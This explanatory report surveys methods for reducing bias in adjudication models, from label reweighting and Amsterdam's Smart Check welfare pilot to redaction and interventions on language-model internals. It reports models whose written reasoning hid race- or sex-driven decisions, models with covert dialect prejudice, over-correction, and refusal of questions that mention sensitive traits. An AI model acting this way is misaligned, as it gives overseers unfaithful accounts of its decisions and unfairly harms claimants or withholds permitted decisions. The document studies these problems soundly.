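| Equal false negative rates | 92.8% |
| Equal false negative and false positive rates | 80.2% |
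| Equal success rates | 69.8% |

Equalising both error rates costs the lender money because its decisions about every group can be only as accurate as those about the group whose defaults it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this because it gives the lender a financial reason to collect better data about that group. They recommend improving the inputs and collecting more data first, and using separate cut-offs only when that is no longer possible.

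### Correcting the labels

None of these methods asks how many of the recorded outcomes were wrong. If the developer knows that adjudicators refused 30% of B's deserving claims, the arithmetic is easy:

deserving claims from B = 350 / (1 − 0.30) = 500

The developer can divide each of the model's forecasts for B by 0.70, which raises the forecast for a deserving claim to 1.00 and B's average to 50%. But this correction depends on knowing that 30% of B's deserving claims were refused, and that rate is usually unknown. If the developer assumed a rate of 20%, the corrected forecasts would imply 438 deserving claims instead of 500. A rate of 40% would imply 583, and landlords would wrongly have to pay the extra 83.

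Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to do without the rate. They assume that the true labels meet some standard of equal treatment, such as equal success rates. They also assume that the people who recorded the outcomes stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. It follows from these assumptions that suitable weights can correct the labels. To find them, the developer:

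1. trains a model with equal weights and compares each group's success rate with the overall rate;
2. raises a coefficient λ for a group whose rate is too low, or lowers it for one whose rate is too high;
3. gives the group's upheld cases a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and its refused cases 1 / (1 + e^λ);
4. retrains the model, and repeats until the gap closes.

For the deposit claims, a λ of 0.62 gives B's upheld claims a weight of 0.65 and its refused claims 0.35. The weighted success rate is then 50%, as it should be, but only if the developer adjusts B's weights alone. If the developer adjusts A's and B's weights at the same pace, a simple model that reproduces the weighted rates will settle at about 42% for both groups. The developer has to decide whether adjudicators were too harsh on B or too generous to A, and can't tell which from the recorded outcomes.

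Jiang and Nachum's most direct test used images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and then measured accuracy against the true labels. An uncorrected model got 88.2% right, a model trained with their method 96.2%, and a model trained on the true labels 97.9%. This is impressive, but Jiang and Nachum gave the method the true share of 2s, a tenth, and developers of adjudication tools seldom have such a figure.

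### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to correct a welfare model is one of the best-documented real cases. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out benefit applications that needed investigation. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained versions of the model and its test results, and published their findings in 2025.

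The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's standard was that the model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group. The city chose this standard because investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, which burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

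The first version failed. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
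| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure, but by the city's own measure it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag someone without Dutch citizenship than a Dutch citizen. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. Human caseworkers, in contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

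The city then reweighted its data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among those who had not needed investigation. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared, but the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between the groups. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap also widened. Before the pilot ended, the City of Amsterdam stated in its entry in the public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

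In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding applications that needed investigation.

Part of the failure probably came from setting the cut-off, 0.56, too low. More than half of the training cases needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the change in the direction of the bias harder to explain. Weights that balance one set of cases may not balance another, and in a pilot of this size some of the change may have been due to chance. The labels were also unreliable because deciding what counted as "investigation-worthy" involved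 subjective judgment, as the city admitted.

Accounts of how the pilot worked differ. According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city gave up its best way to judge the correction during the pilot.

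In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, although some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. The city went back to using caseworkers without having corrected the bias it had measured in their work. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Welfare recipients and their advocates on the city's Participation Council had opposed the project from early on. They argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to groups such as migrant women. Reweighting could not have answered the council's objection, but the city could have tested de Zwart's concern by measuring wrongful flags for combinations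 of traits.

### How the methods compare

No method is best in every case. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that changing how the model is trained usually gives the best compromise between accuracy and equality. Changing the data works with any type of model but offers weaker guarantees about accuracy. Adjusting the model's results avoids the expense of retraining.

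Jiang and Nachum compared their method with two others on ProPublica's COMPAS data, and the results depended heavily on the details. They used race and sex as the protected traits, and their "gap" measures how far the model still was from the standard.

| Method | Equal success rates: error, gap | Equal false negative rates: error, gap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.5%, 0.20 | 31.5%, 0.24 |
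| Adjusting results by group | 32.5%, 0.02 | 31.6%, 0.03 |
| Training under a constraint | 40.2%, 0.05 | 36.9%, 0.11 |
| Jiang and Nachum's weights | 35.4%, 0.02 | 33.6%, 0.08 |

Here, training under a constraint did the worst of the three corrections. Jiang and Nachum used a version that only approximates the constraint, so Agarwal and colleagues' method might have done better. Across five datasets and four standards, Jiang and Nachum's own method had the smallest gap in 15 of 20 comparisons. These errors are all measured against the recorded outcomes, so the table can't show which method came closest to the truth.

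*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) used an evolutionary search to find case weights, and concluded that their effectiveness depends on which measure of fairness the developer is trying to improve. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image-recognition models in which corrections closed gaps between groups by making performance worse for every group. The paper notes a lack of similar research on tables of data, which most outcome predictors use. A developer should therefore report each group's results before and after a correction, not just the gap between groups.

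### US limits on correcting by group

On the COMPAS data, adjusting results by group closed most of the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy. It is also the method most likely to be illegal in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race-norming", in which employment agencies reported how an applicant ranked within the applicant's own racial group. Feldman and colleagues' repair also begins by ranking people within their own group.

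The 1991 ban doesn't cover deposit claims or sentencing. But the Equal Protection Clause allows courts and state agencies to classify people by race only when doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An agency that openly used a cut-off of 0.75 for one race and 0.65 for another would have great difficulty meeting that test.

*Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about New Haven's discarded promotion exam, limits corrections made after the results are known. But the Supreme Court wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

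The argument for choosing a fairer model relies on that passage. A developer who reweights past cases or trains under a fairness constraint can produce a single formula with a single cut-off for everyone. If group membership isn't an input, two people with identical files get the same forecast whatever their race. The 1991 ban doesn't clearly apply either, since it concerns altering a test's results, not deciding which test to use.

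The main objection, which follows from the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of *Ricci*, is that the developer still used race to build the formula. The argument for a common formula seems stronger when the developer is correcting errors than when the aim is only to equalise success rates.

Jiang and Nachum warn that changing labels or inputs could count as training on falsified data, which is one reason they prefer weights. Their criticism applies to massaging, which would give false labels to 75 tenants from A, but not to changing a label after an independent adjudicator has decided the claim again.

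In the deposit example, re-deciding all 1,150 refused claims without knowing the tenants' groups would correct the 150 wrong labels. A model trained on the new labels would forecast 1.00 for every deserving claim and wouldn't need the tenants' groups as an input. This is probably the safest correction legally as well as the most accurate, but the agency would have to pay for 1,150 new decisions.

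## Reducing bias in language models that decide cases

An agency that buys a commercial language model can't correct it by reweighting past cases, because the model learned from a huge amount of text that the agency has never seen. The agency can still remove the parties' identities from each file, or instruct the model not to discriminate. Anyone who controls the model's weights can also train it on people's judgments about which answers are better, or alter how it represents race and sex internally.

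The evidence for these methods is uneven. Prosecutors have used redaction on more than 100,000 real criminal cases, but most tests of instructions and of changes to a model's internals involve hiring decisions. The best-known experiment on preference training includes verdicts, but only in imaginary criminal trials.

### Removing identities from the file

Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, describe software that hides race from US prosecutors while they decide whether to charge a suspect. Harvard Kennedy School's *blind charging* names San Francisco and Yolo County as the pilot offices. The procedure has four steps:

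1. The software searches the police report for mentions of race, hair and eye colour, names, places and the names of officers, whose usual beat a prosecutor may know.
2. It replaces each with a placeholder such as "Victim 1", so the reader can still follow who did what. It keeps the suspect's sex, which may matter in an assault case, and details such as a black jacket.
3. A prosecutor reads the redacted report and records a provisional decision.
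4. A day or two later, the same prosecutor reviews the full file, including any photographs and video, and makes the final decision. The prosecutor has to explain any change.

To test how well a reader could still infer a suspect's race, the researchers took pairs of cases in which only one involved a Black suspect. They measured how often a reader would correctly identify that case. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

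| Reader | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Model given only the alleged offences | 63% |
| Human given the redacted report | 65% to 70% |
| Model given the redacted report | 75% |
| Model given everything except the stated race | 92% |

The human, a member of the research team, did little better than the model given only the alleged offences. But the model given the redacted report detected clues that the human missed, even though it was fairly simple and averaged the numerical representations of the words. A modern language model could probably infer more. Redaction may therefore protect a suspect less when software makes the decision.

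In the pilot, prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases that had a race-blind review and 52% of the others. The difference was not significant when adjusted for the type of case and the prosecutor. However, the office had shown little sign of racial bias in charging beforehand, so there may have been no bias to correct.

Prosecutors changed their provisional decision in 144 of 416 cases, and in 95 of those they dropped a case they had first meant to charge. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that a report without names may make the suspect seem less like a person, which could make prosecutors harsher. Prosecutors may also have expected the full file to contain more evidence, or chosen "charge" when they were unsure.

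### California's race-blind charging law

California has required this kind of review since January 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) require prosecutors' offices to remove stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour. Removing indirect clues such as addresses is optional. If a prosecutor's decision changes between the two reviews, the office must record why and disclose the reason on request once the case is over. Offices may exclude some types of crime if they keep a list of what they excluded and why, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors*.

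Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested a newer version of their own software, which uses the language model GPT-4.1. Prosecutors had used the software on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In 3.3% of a sample of 1,067 police reports, the newer version missed at least one item that the law required it to remove. Including missed locations, the figure was 6.7%, down from 30% for an earlier version that often overlooked abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers used the same reports to find the errors and to measure the improvement.

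The researchers also estimated how much the reports would still reveal about race if the software never missed anything. They used a model to score each report for clues about race, then tested how well those scores ranked suspects within the same county.

| Information available | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| After the redactions that the law requires | 70% |
| After also removing locations, hairstyle and eye colour | 63% |
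| Only the offences, the county's population and the report's structure | 53% |

Making only the redactions the law requires therefore leaves a model 17 percentage points above the last row, and the extra redactions remove about 43% of that gap. California's rule is like deleting the group column from the deposit data but keeping the tenant's district.

Some clues to race have to stay because removing them would change the evidence, as when a quoted victim speaks in a dialect associated with Black Americans. Walia and colleagues also warn that a blinded reader might assume every suspect belongs to the group that is most common in the caseload, and treat everyone worse as a result.

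A randomised trial should show whether race-blind review changes decisions. In a trial registration also titled *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) planned to assign about 49,000 cases in five offices to race-blind or ordinary review and compare the racial gaps in charging. Walia and colleagues say the trial has recently ended but give no results.

Evidence from hiring suggests that language models act on clues to race that remain in anonymised documents. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in more than racial makeup, but the effect shrank when the researchers suppressed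 the models' internal representation of race, so race was probably part of the reason.

### Instructions not to discriminate

Adding a sentence to the prompt is the cheapest correction, and early results were encouraging. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 model 70 hypothetical decisions. Most had nothing to do with law, but they included granting parole, welfare benefits and public housing. The researchers varied each person's age, race and gender, which produced 9,450 questions, and recorded the probability p that the model would answer "yes", always the favourable answer. Their discrimination score is

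score = ln[p / (1 − p)] for the group − ln[p / (1 − p)] for the comparison group

The comparison group was 60-year-old white men. If the model's answer was yes for them half the time, a score of 1 would mean that its answer was yes for the other group 73% of the time.

Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disadvantaged people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when only a name suggested the person's race. Tamkin and colleagues then added various instructions. One stated that discrimination was illegal. Another said the personal details were included only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if they had been removed. Each of these two cut the average score to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 54%. The new decisions still correlated with the old ones at about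 0.92, so the model was not simply answering at random. But the questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the decisions became more accurate.

Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions could fail in more realistic hiring tasks. They gave models real CVs with changed names, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. In a bare version of the task, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. They then added details an employer might plausibly include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants or women over men.

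The gaps were also hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt asked them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

Reading the models' reasons did not reveal the bias either. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned them. The federal judges in Posner and Saran's comparison likewise left sympathy out of their written reasons.

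Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with court files, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about adjudication. Still, the result is another reason to run paired tests on a tool's exact prompt, including details such as the agency's name and mission.

### Training on human preferences

Developers can also train a model to prefer some answers over others. In the usual method, people read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score r, such that

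P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The developer then adjusts the language model's weights to produce answers that score higher. If people consistently mark down racist answers, the model learns to avoid them without any instruction in the prompt. This works only for prejudice that people notice when they compare answers.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested language models for a kind of bias that people could easily miss. They never mentioned race. They showed the models short texts in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar, and in standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations that kept the meaning. Another used unrelated tweets in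 each dialect, because people who use different dialects may also write about different things.

The researchers tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each model to complete a sentence about the person who wrote a given text, and compared the probabilities of possible endings.

- **Character:** The adjectives that models linked most strongly to the dialect included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". On average these were more negative than the stereotypes of African Americans that Americans had reported in any of four surveys since 1933.
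- **Jobs:** Models were less likely to match speakers of the dialect with any job, and the jobs they did match were less prestigious. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most closely linked to the dialect, and professor and economist were among the least.
- **Convictions:** The models learned only that someone was accused of an unspecified crime, with the text as the sole evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.
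- **Death sentences:** For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

The gap in convictions appeared in all four models that could do the task. T5 could not do it because its vocabulary lacked the necessary words, and it was also the only model without a significant gap in death sentences. Further tests suggested that the models were not just reacting to dialects in general or to departures from standard grammar.

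The experiment was very different from a real trial. A tweet is not evidence of whether its writer committed a crime, and a real case file would contain other evidence that might outweigh the dialect. The experiment shows how dialect affects a model's verdict when the model has no other evidence. Dialect could still matter in a close case that depends on whether a witness seems believable.

Hofmann and colleagues measured the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which had not received it, with GPT-3.5, which had. They rated each model's adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

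| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When asked openly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| When judging speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature* in August 2024, reported that the training greatly reduced overt prejudice, while the small change in covert prejudice was not statistically significant. Larger models also showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice. The finding about training rests on one pair of models, which may also have differed in other ways.

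### What newer models do

Dialect prejudice was still widespread in early 2026. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. When a text was in African American English, all 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable, by an average of 31 percentage points. All 19 also called the text less professional and angrier. In a much smaller test, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found that Claude Haiku matched speakers of the dialect with "janitor" 14 times and "software engineer" once. For speakers of standard English, the split was 8 to 7.

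Törnberg's dialect test used only 35 pairs of texts, and it tested whether models call a text unprofessional, which is different from ruling against its writer. Nobody appears to have rerun the mock verdicts on recent models, so the figures of 68.7% and 62.1% describe models that developers replaced long ago.

When biographies were otherwise identical, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points. The average advantage for Arab names was 8 points. Human employers, by contrast, have tended to call back fewer applicants with minority names. However, most of the models also rated people with Black names as more aggressive and less self-disciplined.

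Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to see. An auditor can quickly spot a lower hiring score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", but may not think to compare dialects. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not test it.

Language models don't always show less overt prejudice than covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more positive when race was explicit. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness, and found that naming the dialect made the bias worse. The two tests are not quite the same, since Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people rather than a dialect.

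Kondapally and colleagues also found more bias when a model saw both versions of a tweet side by side than when it rated them separately. This matters for adjudication because a tool that decides a deposit claim has to weigh the tenant's statement against the landlord's. If only one of them writes in a dialect, testing the statements separately could underestimate the tool's bias.

Researchers tried to correct dialect bias by further training a model to give the dialect version of each tweet the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the gap in scores for traits such as intelligence and politeness when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent in side-by-side comparisons.

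### Removing a concept from inside the model

A language model represents each piece of text in a file as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Developers can look for the part of this vector that reflects race or sex and neutralise it.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose that the average vector is (1, 3) for files about tenants from A and (4, 7) for files about tenants from B. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by the length gives a direction for group membership:

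u = (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8)

The projection of a vector v onto u measures how far v points in that direction. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The averages have projections of 3 for A and 8 for B, so the midpoint is b = 5.5. The developer then moves every vector to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (projection of v − b) × u

For a new file with v = (5, 5), the projection is 3 + 4 = 7, which is 1.5 too high. The corrected vector is

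v′ = (5, 5) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.1, 3.8)

Its projection is now 5.5, the same as every other file's. The part of the vector at right angles to u is unchanged. Both groups now have the same average, (2.5, 5).

A vector can still reveal the group when both groups have the same averages. Suppose a third number in the vector is 2 half the time and −2 half the time for A, and always 0 for B. Its average is 0 for both groups, so the method doesn't change it, but its square is 4 for A and 0 for B.

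Gonen and Goldberg gave an early warning about this kind of problem in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They examined word embeddings from which other researchers had removed the gender direction. Most of the bias was gone by the usual measure, which is a word's projection onto that direction. But supposedly neutral words kept much of their old arrangement relative to each other, and much of the information about gender could be recovered from it. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) responded with a method that also reduces a word's similarity to neighbours that are close to it only because of gender.

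Karvonen and Marks had better results when they measured decisions. They used simple invented scenarios to find directions for race and sex in four open models, then applied the correction at every layer while the models screened real CVs. Their version also adjusts for how much each of the model's internal numbers normally varies. Gaps in interview rates, which had reached 11 percentage points, usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The correction also worked when a CV hinted at race through the candidate's college, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction.

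This is consistent with the 2019 warning, since some information about race may well have survived in the models without affecting whom they selected for interviews. For an adjudication tool, whether a party's race affects the decision matters more than whether an expert could still extract it from the numbers.

The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the projection to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

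All of this evidence comes from hiring, and the researchers compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies a related technique to dialect, but it measures how models continue a text, not what they decide.

Removing the group direction from a model that decides cases raises two further difficulties. In a discrimination claim, the claimant's race is part of the facts, so a model that can't represent it properly may misinterpret the case. And a model that has learned from past awards to treat claims from the south of the city as less credible may do so without representing the tenant's group at all, in which case removing the direction would leave that bias in place.

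### Over-correction

In many of these experiments, models favoured the group that anti-bias training was meant to protect. Researchers call this over-correction. Tamkin and colleagues saw it in 2023, and it has since become common in tests that reveal identity through names or explicit statements. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities.

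Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. The people who compared answers may have had different views from the average American voter, or the model may have generalized too broadly from examples designed to counter racism and sexism.

The direction of bias still depends on the model and the wording. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that most models scored non-white candidates higher when a job advert used inclusive language, by up to 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When the advert used coded exclusionary language, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower than white candidates. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which did not involve hiring or law, models choosing between names tended to prefer female names and white-associated names, but the order of the names affected their choices more than gender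 or race did.

Evidence of over-correction in legal tasks is limited. In the JudiFair tests on Chinese judgments, models tended to favour ethnic minority defendants but not women. A pattern found in hiring may not appear in sentencing.

A paired-test result in favour of group B is as much a sign of bias as one against it. Favouring group B today doesn't compensate the 150 tenants whose good claims adjudicators refused in the past, and in a deposit claim the landlord pays for it.

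Two biases can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a tool favours tenants with names typical of B but penalises those who write in a dialect. If 90% of B's tenants gain 1 percentage point and the other 10% lose 9, the average effect on B is zero. The checker would find the problem only by testing names and dialect separately, and then together.

Too much caution can also lead a model to refuse to answer. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) suggests that models with general safety training may refuse a question that mentions a sensitive trait, even when the facts settle it. A tool that declined to decide harassment claims because they mentioned religion would delay the cases of the claimants most in need of protection.

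Instructions can tell a model not to over-correct. One prompt that Tamkin and colleagues tested asked the model to avoid stereotypes and also to avoid favouring historically disadvantaged groups. Moving every vector to the midpoint between two groups is neutral by design, since it shifts both towards each other. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the bias this removed was mostly in favour of Black and female applicants.

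## What correction cannot remove

Every correction depends on an assumption about why the groups' results differ. If the assumption is wrong, the correction creates new errors, and nobody can discover this from past decisions alone. Other evidence can show whether the assumption is right in some situations, but not all.

### Two worlds with the same record

At least two worlds could have produced the 50% and 35% success rates in the deposit example. In the prejudiced world, which the example has mostly assumed so far, each group brings 500 good claims and adjudicators wrongly refuse 150 of B's. In the accurate world, B brings only 350 good claims and adjudicators decide every case correctly.

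Suppose the training data are identical in both worlds. In these data, 150 of B's refused claims include an official's note that the tenant's photographs were unconvincing. The notes are unfair in the prejudiced world and right in the accurate one, but the data don't include the photographs.

| | Tool repeats past decisions | Tool also upholds the 150 disputed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced world | 150 tenants lose money they are owed | No errors |
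| Accurate world | No errors | 150 landlords pay money they do not owe |

The record fits the possibilities between these two extremes equally well. If 400 of B's claims were good, repeating past decisions would deny 50 tenants money they were owed, while upholding all 150 disputed claims would make 100 landlords pay wrongly. Collecting more claims of the same kind would only make the estimate of B's 35% rate more precise.

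*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from a different field. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels on photographs of faces but kept the correct ones. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups grew from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the correct labels, but appeared to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted ones.

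In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that virtually every method for making algorithms fair assumes something about how the data arose. They distinguish the quality that a decision should depend on, such as whether a landlord owes the deposit, from the measurements available to the decision-maker. One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect that quality. Another, "we're all equal", is that groups don't differ in the quality itself, so a gap between groups in the measurements must be an error.

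If the files measure people accurately ("what you see is what you get"), treating similar files similarly is fair, but forcing the groups' results to match is not. If the groups are equal ("we're all equal") but the measurements are skewed, treating similar files similarly passes the skew on, while matching the results avoids discrimination. The four-fifths rule therefore makes sense only if the groups are roughly equal.

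"We're all equal" can also be adopted as a policy rather than held as a belief. A college may decide to ignore differences in exam results because applicants didn't choose their schools. An adjudicator has much less freedom to do this because, in a tenancy dispute, for example, the landlord would have to pay for that decision.

### When a fairness constraint finds the right rule

Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under some conditions, a developer can recover the right decisions from a prejudiced record by requiring equal false negative rates during training.

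Suppose that adjudicators upheld all 500 of A's good claims but refused 300 of B's 500, and that the training data don't show why they chose those 300. A model trained only to agree with past decisions would refuse all 500 of B's good claims, because that contradicts 200 decisions instead of 300. Under the constraint, a model that refused all of B's good claims would also have to refuse all of A's, which would contradict another 500 decisions, or 700 in total. Upholding every good claim from both groups contradicts only 300, so the constraint leads the model to the right rule.

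The proof needs several conditions:

- The record for group A is accurate.
- The best possible rule upholds the same share of each group's claims and is wrong equally often for both.
- The only false labels are good claims from B that adjudicators refused, and they refused these at random.
- There are enough data to rule out chance patterns.
- Group A is large enough, and outcomes are predictable enough, to outweigh the false labels.

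If B brings a share r of all claims, the best rule has an error rate of η, and adjudicators refused a share v of B's good claims, the last condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η] > 0

Here r = 0.5, η = 0 and v = 0.6, so the left side is 0.4 and the condition holds. If B brought 80% of the claims and adjudicators had refused 90% of B's good claims, the left side would be −0.44. The condition would fail, and training would produce a model that satisfies the constraint by refusing every claim.

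The theorem also covers records from which some of B's claims are missing. Suppose each group has 250 good claims and 750 bad ones. Adjudicators refuse half of B's good claims, and 500 of B's tenants with bad claims never file. The record then contains 125 successes out of 500 for B and 250 out of 1,000 for A, or 25% for both. Comparing success rates would reveal nothing wrong, and reweighting the cases to match those rates would change nothing. Training that requires equal false negative rates would still produce the right rule.

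However, the developer doesn't know whether the two groups' claims meet the condition of being equally good. If the 300 refused claims had been bad for reasons missing from the data, the record would look the same, and the constraint would wrongly make 300 landlords pay. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) describes the original setting as stylised and extends the result to any distribution of data. The extended result still requires the most accurate rule to be a fair one.

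The assumption that refusals are random is also unrealistic. In Baldus's study of Georgia murder cases, race mattered mainly in cases in the middle range of severity. If adjudicators likewise treat B unfairly mainly in close cases, the proof doesn't apply.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

In bail cases, the right answer is often missing because a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because they exist only for the cases that earlier decision-makers let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is pervasive beyond criminal justice. Lenders, for instance, never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

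*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proves that a tool made fair to the people in such a sample can still be unfair to the population it will judge.

Suppose a tool scores defendants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to return to court. In both group A and group B, the scores of those who would return are spread evenly between 50 and 100. Judges released all of these defendants from A, but only those with scores above 75 from B. The developer sets a cut-off for each group so that the tool would wrongly detain 10% of the released defendants who returned. The cut-off is 55 for A and 77.5 for B.

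The tool would wrongly detain 55% of the people in B who would return, because they score below 77.5, compared with 10% of those in A who would return. A single cut-off of 55 would have treated the groups equally. But in the sample of released defendants it would have looked unfair to A, because it would have wrongly detained 10% of A's members and none of B's.

In Kallus and Zhou's proof, the unfairness left after correction equals the difference between how much selection distorts one group's error rate and how much it distorts the other's. If judges' choices distorted both rates equally, the correction would work even though the sample is selective.

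Researchers trained a model to predict which suspects had no weapon, using records of the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover only the people whom officers stopped. They then adjusted the model so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in those records. They estimated that, among innocent people in the city's whole population, the adjusted model would target 11% of white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

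To make this estimate, Kallus and Zhou gave more weight to stops of people whose race and police precinct were under-represented in the records. A developer can use similar weights to correct a tool, but only if the data include everything that influenced who entered the sample. If a judge detained a defendant for seeming evasive and nobody recorded that reason, the weights can't account for it. The city figures also depend on the assumption that, within each precinct and race, the people whom officers left alone resembled those they stopped.

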